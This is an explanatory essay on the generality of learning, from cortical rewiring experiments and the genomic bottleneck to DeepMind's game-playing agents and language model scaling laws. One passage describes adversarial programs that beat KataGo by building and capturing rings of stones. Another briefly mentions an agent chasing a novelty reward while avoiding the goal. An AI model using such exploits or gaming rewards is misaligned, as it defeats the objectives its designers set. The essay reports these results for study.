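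Jeff Hawkins, who invented the Palm handheld computer before turning to brain theory, took the idea further in his 2004 book *On Intelligence*. The Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* quotes his conclusion that all cortical regions perform "a common algorithm", and objects that Mountcastle claimed only that the columns process signals in a similar way. The objection is fair, because a repeated circuit need not be a general learner. An amplifier treats speech and music the same way and learns from neither. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, popularised the stronger version among AI researchers as the "one learning algorithm" hypothesis. He illustrated it with experiments in which ferrets came to see with the part of the brain that normally handles sound.

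### The rewired ferrets

Signals from the eye normally travel to the visual part of the *thalamus*, a relay station deep in the brain, and from there to the visual cortex. Signals from the ear take a parallel route through the auditory thalamus to the auditory cortex. Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT redirected visual signals onto the auditory route in ferrets. The researchers operated one day after birth, before fibres from the thalamus had grown into the cortex. They cut the auditory thalamus off from its usual input and destroyed the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure where many fibres from the eye normally end. Fibres from the eye then grew into the auditory thalamus. The researchers did not disturb the route from there to the auditory cortex, so the auditory cortex developed on visual input.

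In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) studied 17 adult ferrets, six of them rewired. In a normal visual cortex, many cells respond best to edges at a particular angle. Neighbouring cells mostly prefer similar angles, and patches for different angles meet like slices of a cake at points called pinwheels. The rewired auditory cortex developed both features, but with a cruder layout.

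| | Normal visual cortex | Rewired auditory cortex |
|---|---|---|
| How sharply cells prefer one angle | Sharply | About as sharply |
| Pinwheels per square millimetre | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Patches of cells preferring one angle | Smaller, regularly spaced | Larger, less regular |
| Response to stripes about twice as wide | About half as strong | Almost none |

These maps come from only four rewired and three normal animals, and the normal response to wide stripes comes from just one animal. The auditory cortex of two ordinary ferrets didn't respond to stripes. In the rewired animals, the long-range connections within the auditory cortex had changed too, although the surgery hadn't touched them. When the researchers injected a tracer at one spot, it labelled about 12 patches of connected cells, as in the visual cortex, compared with four in a normal auditory cortex.

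Sarah Pallas and Laurie von Melchner, also of Sur's laboratory, tested whether the animals could use this activity. According to Pallas's laboratory, the ferrets could perceive light with their auditory cortex. The researchers trained them to respond differently to lights and sounds, then showed them lights in a part of the visual field that only the rewired pathway covered. The ferrets responded as they did to other lights. Destroying the normal visual pathway had little effect on this response, but destroying the rewired auditory cortex largely abolished it. The ferrets could also distinguish fine stripes from coarse ones, though with lower acuity than normal vision provides. Pallas's laboratory later found that the rewiring impaired the hearing that remained in the rewired cortex.

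Sur drew a moderate conclusion, saying in MIT News' *MIT researcher finds that part of brain used for hearing can learn* that environmental input doesn't "write on a blank slate". Anna Roe, who worked with Sur on the first rewiring experiments in the 1980s, is more enthusiastic. In a 2025 interview, *On curiosity, neuroscience, and building interdisciplinary bridges*, she recalls concluding that cortical columns are "ubiquitous and adaptable". Her later imaging also found columns in a higher visual area that responds to depth and illusory outlines, so the repeated structure isn't confined to the first stage of vision.

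Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, accept the ferret results but not the usual interpretation. They think the auditory cortex applied a generic operation, detecting a signal, to a new input. Sur's group had already suggested that the primary sensory areas all do much the same thing to whatever input they receive. Makin and Krakauer add that nobody knows whether the prefrontal cortex, which has a different architecture, could have done the same. Their account of the behaviour is slightly unfair, because distinguishing stripes takes more than detecting light, though it may not require the map of angles.

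The evidence supports Mountcastle's idea of a repeated circuit under either interpretation, at least in the sensory areas. The evidence for the claim about learning is weaker, because if two areas already have similar circuits, one may need to learn little to do the other's job. The new long-range connections show that visual input shaped the auditory cortex, but not that a different input could have shaped it to perform an arbitrary function.

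### People born blind

People blind from birth seem to be the human equivalent of the ferrets. Their visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille or listen to complex sounds. Researchers have tested whether this activity is useful by disrupting it with magnetic pulses. In one study that Makin and Krakauer review, pulses at the back of the head doubled the number of Braille reading errors.

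They have doubts about that result, partly because it is too strong. The pulses disrupted Braille reading more over the visual area than over the area that handles touch in the reading hand, and a visual area that only helped with touch shouldn't matter more than the touch area itself. Later work found that such pulses also disrupt how blind people process word meanings, so the Braille errors may have had little to do with touch. The effect of a pulse can also spread to other parts of the brain.

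Other evidence suggests that visual areas in blind people keep their usual function but take a different input. One area responds to the sight of body parts in sighted people and to hand shapes explored by touch in blind people. In another area, the sounds of different kinds of object produce patterns of activity in blind people that resemble those produced by pictures in sighted people. Sighted people also have some of this ability. When they learn to read Braille by touch, they start to use an area that normally recognises written words.

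Surgeons have also removed dense cataracts from children as old as 12 who had been blind from birth. The children could see something immediately, and even experienced the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make two equal bars look unequal. If touch and hearing had taken over the visual cortex, they should have taken much longer to see. Some light may have got through the cataracts, but Makin and Krakauer also cite an experiment in which fish developed visual circuits without any neural activity to guide them.

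Brain damage provides a similar test. The online essay *How uniform is the neocortex?* describes a patient whose right hemisphere took over the left's functions, and infers that the right must have been capable of them. Makin and Krakauer reply that the right hemisphere already does some language processing in most people, and that after an early stroke language moves to the matching area on the other side of the brain. They add that most children who have a stroke around the time of birth develop lifelong disabilities. That would be surprising if healthy cortex could easily learn any missing skill.

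Makin and Krakauer conclude that the cortex cannot take on just any function, even early in development. Genes largely set each area's identity, though electrical activity adjusts it somewhat, and mature areas differ in their molecules, cell structure and connections. The essay on cortical uniformity concedes a related limit to its own evidence, since stem cells also start out alike and become whatever their surroundings call for, but they do this by following developmental triggers, without any general ability to process data.

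### How much a genome can specify

A separate argument for a general learner is that the genome is too small to list the brain's connections. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each has four possible values, or two bits, so the genome can hold 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. The brain has roughly 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the connections between them. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so listing where each synapse leads would take 3.6 quadrillion bits, or 450 terabytes. That is about 580,000 times what the genome can hold, without counting how strong each connection is. SciTechDaily reports a similar estimate of 400,000.

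Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, calls this mismatch the *genomic bottleneck*. The genome can't contain a wiring list, so it must contain rules for growing a brain. This doesn't show that most of the wiring comes from learning, or that the learning algorithm is simple.

A short growth rule can determine a huge number of connections without any learning. For example, "connect each cell of type A to the ten nearest cells of type B" specifies ten billion synapses if there are a billion cells of type A. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024) notes that the need for compression implies orderly rules of development. Those rules can produce a specialised circuit as easily as a general one.

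At 50 characters a line, 775 megabytes would hold more than 15 million lines of code, whereas a programmer can write basic gradient descent in a few dozen. The genome has room for a simple universal learner, or for several hundred specialised mechanisms of a megabyte each. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, its size sets an upper limit on the length of the recipe for the brain but doesn't show how much shorter the essential part is. Even that limit depends on the living cell that reads the DNA, much as a program's length depends on the programming language. A short recipe can also be very hard to find, and evolution had hundreds of millions of years to produce this one.

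Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, showed how much ability can fit through such a bottleneck. Their artificial genome was a small network that took the labels of two neurons in a larger network and output the strength of the connection between them. Before any learning of its own, the larger network could recognise images nearly as well as a fully trained one. The researchers had optimised the small network beforehand, much as evolution optimises an animal's genome.

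### Zador's case against pure learning

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome, not from clever learning algorithms. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and a colt can walk within hours. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and a mouse raised by foster parents of another species still digs like its biological parents. Even the most efficient learning algorithm could not explain these behaviours, because the animals have had almost no relevant data.

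Zador explains the advantage with two imaginary species, one born with 98 per cent of its adult abilities and another born with 50 per cent that needs a month to learn the rest. If both end up equally capable, the first will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive and they reproduce sooner. Learning is worth the delay when conditions change too fast for evolution to keep up, or when it leads to better final performance. For example, an animal can inherit a tendency to look for fruit trees, but it has to learn where the local ones are.

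Most behaviour is partly innate and partly learned. When young rats first leave the nest, an innate mapping system in the *hippocampus*, a structure involved in memory, immediately begins to learn a map of their surroundings. The neocortex works with the hippocampus and many other structures. It contains only about a fifth of the brain's neurons, and most of the others are in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. Older structures beneath the cortex regulate hunger, fear and reward, and so influence what the cortex learns about. Even if every cortical column ran the same algorithm, the whole brain would still combine a general learner with many specialised parts.

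Zador's examples apply least well to humans, who, as he says, may spend more time learning than any other animal. A spider's hunting instinct doesn't explain how a person learns algebra. In 2019 he also doubted that scaling up existing methods would match even simple animals, and said that artificial networks couldn't approach a four-year-old's language or reasoning. Language models have since proved the second claim wrong. But he thinks the human brain uses no fundamentally new neurobiological principle that a mouse's lacks, and he attributes much of human intelligence to a larger and more elaborate neocortex. This supports the idea of a common design that improves with size, and people who expect rapid AI progress argue similarly from the small differences between humans and chimpanzees.

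The bottleneck also complicates Amodei's suggestion that pretraining partly does for a model what evolution did for people. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, about 260 times the capacity of the genome. Evolution can't have passed on nearly as many facts as pretraining puts into a model. It must have passed on mostly ways of growing, learning and wanting things. If those let people learn so much from so little, a model may not acquire them just by training on more text.

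### From the cortex to artificial networks

The ferrets provide evidence of method generality. Similar tissue developed useful responses to two kinds of input, but each piece of cortex had to develop with its own input. An auditory cortex that had learned to hear did not then transfer that skill to vision, and the damage to the ferrets' remaining hearing suggests that the two senses competed for space. A person has many skills at once and transfers some of them, but also has inherited brain areas, instincts and subcortical structures that a simple learning algorithm lacks.

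Artificial networks and the sensory cortex sometimes learn similar features. The essay on cortical uniformity counts this as evidence that both are general pattern recognisers, because many different learning algorithms extract patterns from sights and sounds that overlap with those in the sensory cortex. But if many methods all find edges in pictures, it is probably because pictures contain many edges. Since such different algorithms can produce similar patterns, the resemblance is a poor guide to which algorithm the brain uses.

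There are also good reasons to think the brain and artificial neural networks learn by different algorithms. Training software usually works out how to change each weight by sending information about the final error backwards through every layer of the network. Known changes in synapses depend largely on the activity of the cells they connect, and neuroscientists have not established that the brain computes anything equivalent to those error signals. The amounts of data differ too. Zador mentions an image system that trained on more than ten million questions with answers. A child would have to ask one question every second, day and night, for nearly four months to get as many. Pretraining on text needs no labels, but it does not resolve Amodei's puzzle about sample efficiency.

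The brain shows that a physical system can learn a very wide range of skills on very little power, starting from instructions short enough to fit in the genome. Gradient descent might reach the same breadth in a different way, but we can't infer how much power or data it would need from how little the brain uses.

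## Games: one training method, many games

Games provide more direct evidence about an artificial learning method than the brain does, because researchers can run the same method on one game after another and record the resources it uses. DeepMind did this for more than a decade. Over that time, its systems needed less human help and covered more games, but most were trained from random weights for each new game.

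### DQN and the Atari games

The Atari 2600 was a home console from the late 1970s, with games such as *Pong*, *Breakout* and *Space Invaders*. In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind tested a system named DQN (deep Q-network) on 49 of its games. DQN received only the pixels on the screen, the list of possible actions and the score.

For each action $a$ in a situation $s$, DQN estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total reward it will collect if it takes that action and plays well afterwards. A discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The *Q-learning* rule corrects the estimate after every action:

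$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new situation, and $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose that in *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the estimate for moving left is 5. The agent moves left and scores 1 point, and the best action in the new situation has an estimate of 8. With $\gamma = 0.9$, moving left now looks worth $1 + 0.9 \times 8 = 8.2$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the estimate moves halfway to that value, from 5 to 6.6. Estimates improve first for actions just before a reward, and the improvement spreads backwards to earlier actions as the agent keeps playing.

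The possible screens are far too numerous to keep a table of estimates, so DQN calculates the estimates with a neural network. Gradient descent narrows the gap between the old estimate and the new target. An older copy of the network supplies the target, which stops the target from shifting at every step. DQN also trains on samples from a store of past play, a technique called *experience replay*. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that performance fell severely without experience replay.

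DQN used the same network design and settings for all 49 games, but the researchers trained a separate network for each. They scored the results on a scale where random play gets 0 and a professional games tester gets 100. DQN beat earlier machine-learning methods in 43 games and scored above 75 in more than half of the 49. In *Breakout* it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall, so that the ball bounced around behind the bricks and knocked them out.

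The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that games with long stretches without reward, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, remained a problem. If hundreds of random actions earn nothing, Q-learning has no reward to spread back to earlier actions.

DQN had to learn each game from nothing, although its designers no longer had to describe the game to it. Kumaran and Hassabis point out that people pick up *Breakout* quickly because they already know how a ball bounces off a wall. DQN started without such knowledge, and because it used a fresh network for every game, it couldn't carry what it learned from one game to the next.

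### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

Go requires players to look much further ahead than most Atari games do. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo combined a network that suggested moves, a network that estimated who would win, and a search through possible continuations. It drew heavily on human knowledge, since DeepMind first trained the move network to imitate human experts and gave the program hand-made descriptions of board positions.

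Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues removed both in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, began with random moves and learned only by playing against itself, which is called *self-play*. A single network takes the positions of the stones and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.

This network guides a procedure called *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores one line of play at a time. For each possible move, the search records how often it has tried the move ($N$), the average value of the positions that followed ($Q$), and the probability the network gave the move ($P$). It then tries the move with the highest value of

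$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

The second term is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly or that the search has rarely tried. The table shows a made-up position after 100 visits, with $c = 1$.

| Move | Average value $Q$ | Probability $P$ | Visits $N$ | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.6 | 80 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.3 | 19 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
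| C | 0.30 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The search tries C next, although C has looked worst so far, because one visit is weak evidence. If C keeps doing badly, its bonus shrinks and the search returns to A.

AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 of these simulations for each move, in about 0.4 seconds. The moves that the search visits most are usually much better than the ones the network first suggests, so training adjusts the network to predict the search's moves and the winner of the game. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which produces better moves for the network to learn from.

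After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours and 4.9 million games of self-play it beat that version 100–0. People later used this result as evidence about takeoff speed. An identical network trained on human games predicted experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and came to prefer some that professionals had never played. But it was late to understand ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early.

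AlphaGo Zero's strength came from its network design and search as well as its learning algorithm. In a controlled comparison, a network design borrowed from image recognition added over 600 points on the *Elo scale* of playing strength, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. A player with a 600-point lead wins about 97 per cent of games. Search added even more. After a longer training run of 40 days, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185, but its network playing without search was rated 3,055, slightly below the AlphaGo of 2015.

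AlphaGo Zero still had perfect knowledge of the rules. It used them to work out which moves were legal, how each simulated move would change the board, and who had won. Its designers also built in the 19-by-19 grid and the fact that a Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections.

### From Go to chess and shogi

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with a program called AlphaZero. AlphaZero dropped the board symmetries used for Go, because pawns only move forward and rotating a chessboard therefore changes the game. It used the same network design and settings for all three games, except for the amount of random exploration, which depended on the typical number of legal moves. Each game still had its own trained network and its own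 encoding of pieces and moves. The chess encoding, for example, covered 4,672 possible moves and included castling rights and repeated positions.

*AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that in the final evaluation the program won 155 of 1,000 games and lost six against Stockfish, a leading chess program full of rules and heuristics written by people. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish. It also won 91.2 per cent of its games against Elmo, a champion shogi program, and 61 per cent against AlphaGo Zero.

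DeepMind announced that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. It generated the practice games on 5,000 of its first-generation TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips, so those four hours would have taken one chip more than two years. According to VentureBeat, the final version used the same number of chips to train on Go for 13 days, or about 178 chip-years. The finished player needed far less hardware, running on a single machine with four TPUs.

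### MuZero and Agent57

AlphaZero could plan because it could calculate exactly what a move would do. In most real tasks, the effects of an action can't be calculated exactly. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which learns a model to plan with instead. One part of the network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A second part takes a hidden state and an imagined action and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. A third estimates the best move and the eventual outcome. The search then uses hidden states instead of real positions.

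Training only requires a hidden state to support accurate predictions of rewards, good moves and outcomes, so the state doesn't have to look like a chessboard. The table shows how much less human help this approach needed than the earlier programs did.

| Supplied by people | AlphaGo (2016) | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert games to imitate | Yes | No | No | No |
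| Hand-made features of positions | Yes | No | No | No |
| Symmetries of the board | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rules for calculating imagined moves | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Legal moves in the actual position | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Input arranged as a grid | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and beat the previous best method in 42 of 57 Atari games. The settings varied somewhat, with 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. In Go, MuZero kept getting stronger with searches up to a hundred times longer than those it had trained with. In Atari, longer searches stopped helping at about 100 simulations, probably because the learned model was less accurate.

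MuZero's median Atari score was more than 20 times the human tester's, but it still failed completely at some games. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) point out in *Agent57* that it did no better than random play at *Venture* while scoring 27,469 per cent of the human level at *Beam Rider*. That one game adds about 480 percentage points to an average over 57 games, so they capped every score at 100 per cent to ensure that a very high score in one game couldn't offset failure in another. MuZero's capped average was 89.9 per cent.

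Their own system, Agent57, reached 100, making it the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the human benchmark in all 57 games. For games like *Montezuma's Revenge*, it uses an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. This extra reward can backfire. In a test where touching a coin ended the episode, an agent could get the most novelty reward by avoiding the coin and visiting everywhere else. Agent57 therefore learns 32 ways of playing, ranging from strongly favouring unfamiliar situations to seeking only points, and a separate controller learns which of them scores highest in the current game.

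The 32 ways of playing also differ in how much they discount the future. In *Skiing*, the player learns the penalty for a missed gate only at the end of the run. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps 0.004 per cent of its value, and with $\gamma = 0.9999$ it keeps 90 per cent. Using $\gamma = 0.9999$ for every game made training unstable. Agent57 uses the same settings for every game, but they include a procedure for choosing these values, so the algorithm does some of the tuning that a researcher might have done for each game.

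Agent57 passed the human benchmark in 51 games within 5 billion frames, but *Skiing* took 78 billion. At 60 frames a second, that is about 41 years of continuous play. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a successor that cut the experience needed by a factor of about 200, to roughly two and a half months. Better algorithms can therefore save a great deal of data. But researchers had spent years developing them on the same few dozen games, so progress on those games may overstate how well the methods would do on new ones.

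### Dreamer and a machine-made learning rule

The best test of a general method is to run it on very different tasks without changing its settings. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues did this with the third version of an algorithm called Dreamer in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025). With one configuration, it outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists Atari games, simulated physical control and *Minecraft* among Dreamer's domains.

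Dreamer, like MuZero, learns a model of its environment, but its model must also reconstruct what the agent sees. The agent then practises on sequences of events that the model generates. Rewards vary widely in size between tasks, so researchers would normally have to adjust the settings. Dreamer compresses large numbers with a logarithm, turning a reward of 1 into about 0.7 and a reward of 1,000 into about 6.9, so that one step size can suit both.

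Dreamer was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in *Minecraft* from scratch, without human data or graded lessons. A player has to gather wood, make tools and use them to mine stone and iron before reaching a diamond, so early actions lead to a diamond only much later. According to *TransDreamerV3* (2025), Dreamer collects diamonds only occasionally, possibly because its memory is too short. Dreamer also uses a separate model for each domain. The original preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), leaves a single world model across domains to future research.

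People designed all these learning rules. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) called it an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to basic ideas such as estimates of future reward. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) reported strong evidence that one could. The system ran many agents in many environments and adjusted the agents' learning rule, keeping changes that led to more reward. The resulting rule has agents predict things that no researcher had specified, including upcoming large rewards and how uncertain their own choices will become.

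*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that a rule discovered on the 57 Atari games averaged 13.86 on them over the middle half of the results, or nearly 14 times the human level. That was better than any rule designed by hand, though the system had developed it on those same games. More tellingly, the rule also worked on unfamiliar benchmarks, including the dungeon game *NetHack*. A second rule, discovered on a more varied set of 103 environments, performed better still.

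In this case a way of learning carries over, not a skill, so an agent that uses the rule still begins *NetHack* knowing nothing about dungeons. The result still matters for the "solve intelligence" strategy because it shows compute and varied experience improving the learning algorithm itself. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes a related DeepMind project in which AlphaEvolve, a language-model system, writes and tests new algorithms for games with hidden information, such as poker. MuZero didn't address such games. AlphaEvolve's algorithms also beat the best ones designed by people.

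### Altered games and odd opponents

A person who plays *Pong* well can still play if the opponent slows down. To test whether trained agents can do the same, researchers built *HackAtari* (2024), a set of 50 variations on 16 Atari games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) used HackAtari to simplify games and found that agents systematically failed at the easier versions, whichever algorithm had trained them.

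This happens because agents learn shortcuts. In *Pong*, the computer's paddle follows the ball, so its position is a good clue to where the ball is. An agent can learn to watch the paddle instead of the ball and score just as well until the paddle stops behaving as usual. Which strategy it learns from the original game therefore depends on its inductive bias. People bring expectations about balls and opponents from outside the game, which may largely explain why they find the altered versions easy. The experiment tested agents that had seen only one version of one game, so it doesn't support a conclusion as sweeping as the title's, but it is good evidence that an agent can reach a superhuman score without understanding the game as a person does.

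DeepMind conceded much of this when it announced AlphaZero's final results, saying that AI systems often failed "when presented with even slightly modified tasks".

Go programs have a similar weakness even under unchanged rules. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, a superhuman open-source Go program that also learns through self-play. These programs were not good at Go in general. They let KataGo form a ring of stones, surrounded it, and captured it when KataGo failed to detect the threat. The attack worked even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

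Self-play explains the gap fairly well. KataGo trained on millions of games against opponents like itself, which rarely play this way. Training barely penalises errors in rare positions, as Li and Teng found for predictors in rare environments. An opponent can then steer the game into those positions.

KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker still won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 version. The developer then added positions from that attack too. Another attacker, which built a larger and more oblong ring, won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. These win rates are lower than those against the undefended program, so the extra training helped. But KataGo had apparently learned to handle particular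 rings better than it had learned the general idea that a surrounded ring can die.

### XLand and varied training

If agents fail at altered games because they have seen only one version, training them on many versions should help. DeepMind tried this on a large scale with XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes how a program generated the landscapes and the multiplayer games that agents played in them. DeepMind trained several generations of agents, each of which started by learning from the best agent of the previous generation. It counted progress only if agents improved across a wide range of tasks, including the ones they were worst at.

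The final agents showed broad ability on tasks held out from training, with no further practice and no human demonstrations at any stage. They failed completely on only a small share of the tasks, which people couldn't do either. This result counters the objection that reinforcement learning produces only narrow experts, and it is consistent with Amodei's view that broad data makes models generalise.

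But the held-out tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks, with the same physics, objects and simulated body for the agent. An XLand agent could handle a new game in XLand, but the experiment gives no reason to expect it to play chess or *Breakout*. Training on more domains can widen a model's range. DeepMind's later system Gato, for example, used one network to imitate many specialised agents, but that is mainly model generality. The work on games provides strong evidence for method generality, some for transfer between closely related tasks, and very little for transfer between different games.

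### Why games suit reinforcement learning

Even the evidence that the method is general comes from tasks that suit reinforcement learning unusually well. The first advantage is that games can be simulated quickly and with little waste. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, or about 1,360 a second, and each loss wasted only a little electricity. MuZero didn't need the rules, but it still used 20 billion frames of each Atari game, equivalent to more than ten years of play. A robot can't attempt a physical task 44 million times in nine hours, and its failures can break things. A medical researcher may wait years for the result of one trial.

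Games also have a clear reward, although even Atari games become hard when the reward comes late or rarely, as in *Skiing* and *Montezuma's Revenge*. In board games, self-play always supplies an opponent of about the right strength, so the problem gets harder as the learner improves, without anyone having to write a new one. Curing a disease has no equivalent of self-play, and researchers often disagree about whether an early result counts as progress.

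## Language models: one network for many tasks

DeepMind needed a new network for almost every game, whereas a single language model can translate, write software, summarise reports and answer medical questions. Most of its knowledge comes from one training task, predicting text. This makes language models the clearest case of model generality so far. It is harder to tell how much transfer they show, because the internet contains a little of almost everything, so few tasks are wholly absent from their training data.

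### What prediction teaches

Predicting text well takes many different skills. To predict what follows "17 × 24 =", a network has to multiply. The next move in a recorded chess game depends on what a good player would do, and the last paragraph of a medical case report depends on the diagnosis.

The pretraining loss is an average over all the tokens in a text. For $T$ tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

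where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers call this the *cross-entropy loss*. With natural logarithms its unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits. *Perplexity* is the same quantity on another scale, $e^L$. A loss of 2.0 nats is a perplexity of 7.4, which means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. At 1.9 nats the perplexity is 6.7.

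That small improvement can reflect a great deal of learning. Suppose a network predicts only that the answer to 17 × 24 has three digits, and spreads its probability evenly over the 900 possibilities. Its loss on the answer is 6.8 nats. A network that can multiply might give 408 a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.1. If such answers make up one token in a million, learning to multiply lowers the average loss by less than 0.00001 nats. It would take about 15,000 skills of that size to lower the loss from 2.0 to 1.9. Spelling and grammar affect nearly every sentence, so gradient descent tends to learn them first and rarer skills later, after the larger reductions in loss.

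Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured how steadily the loss falls in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. With enough data, their formula for a network with $N$ weights was

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8\times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

This gives a loss of 2.38 nats for a billion weights, 1.99 for ten billion and 1.67 for a hundred billion, so each tenfold increase in size cuts the loss by about 16 per cent. Similar formulas hold for data and compute. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because the loss it gives falls towards zero and no model could predict every word people write. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) added a minimum loss to the formula and estimated it at 1.69 nats for their data. Genewein and colleagues call scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range but note cases where simple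 ones fail.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues also tested their models on text that differed from the training set, such as books and Wikipedia articles. The loss was higher on this text, but by a roughly constant amount, so a model that improved on its training distribution improved about as much on the others, regardless of its size or how long it had trained. This is transfer between kinds of English prose, which are much more alike than chess and Go, but it means that a laboratory can improve many kinds of prediction by reducing the loss on the training distribution.

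### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

By then, OpenAI had found that the breadth of the training text matters too. GPT-1 (2018) had 117 million weights and trained on about 7,000 unpublished books. It was useful mainly as a starting point. For each task, such as judging whether one sentence implies another, the researchers trained a separate version further on labelled examples, and that version did only that task. These versions beat the previous best systems on nine of twelve tasks.

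For GPT-2 (2019), OpenAI collected about eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and made the network more than ten times larger. Amodei credits the broad data for the model's ability to generalise. GPT-2 could attempt tasks without further training. If a user put "TL;DR:" after an article, the model produced a rough summary, because people on the internet often write a summary after those letters.

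GPT-2's translations are more informative about transfer. The researchers had filtered out pages that weren't in English, and a later check found only about 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes of text. GPT-2 could still translate French into English, though badly. It did about as well as some earlier systems designed to learn translation without paired sentences. Those systems had typically used about 500 times as much French, so GPT-2's ability must have come mostly from what it had learned about English.

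GPT-3 (2020) was over a hundred times larger again, with 175 billion weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that it could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given "hot → cold, tall → short, early →", such a model continues with "late" without any change to its weights. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. It resembles the earlier example of the network that infers from a run of heads which coin produced it, since the model infers from the examples what kind of document it has to continue.

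Arithmetic tests helped show whether GPT-3 was just recalling answers. With examples in the prompt, it got every two-digit addition right, about 80 per cent of three-digit ones and 9 per cent of five-digit ones. The researchers searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17. Many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that the model was calculating. The next largest version, with 13 billion weights, got only about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions right. A particular skill can therefore improve suddenly while the loss falls smoothly.

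### A common factor in benchmark scores

If one training task produces many skills, better models should be better at nearly everything. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) tested this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, using dozens of public models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They applied *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted average of the scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second that accounts for the most of the remaining variation, and so on.

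The first component accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation and the first three for about 97 per cent. The first was close to an overall average, while the second and third mostly separated mathematics and programming from the rest. Within a family of models built by the same recipe, the components rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Other researchers now use the first component for forecasting. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), for example, predicts it from a model's compute or release date, then uses it to predict the model's success as an agent.

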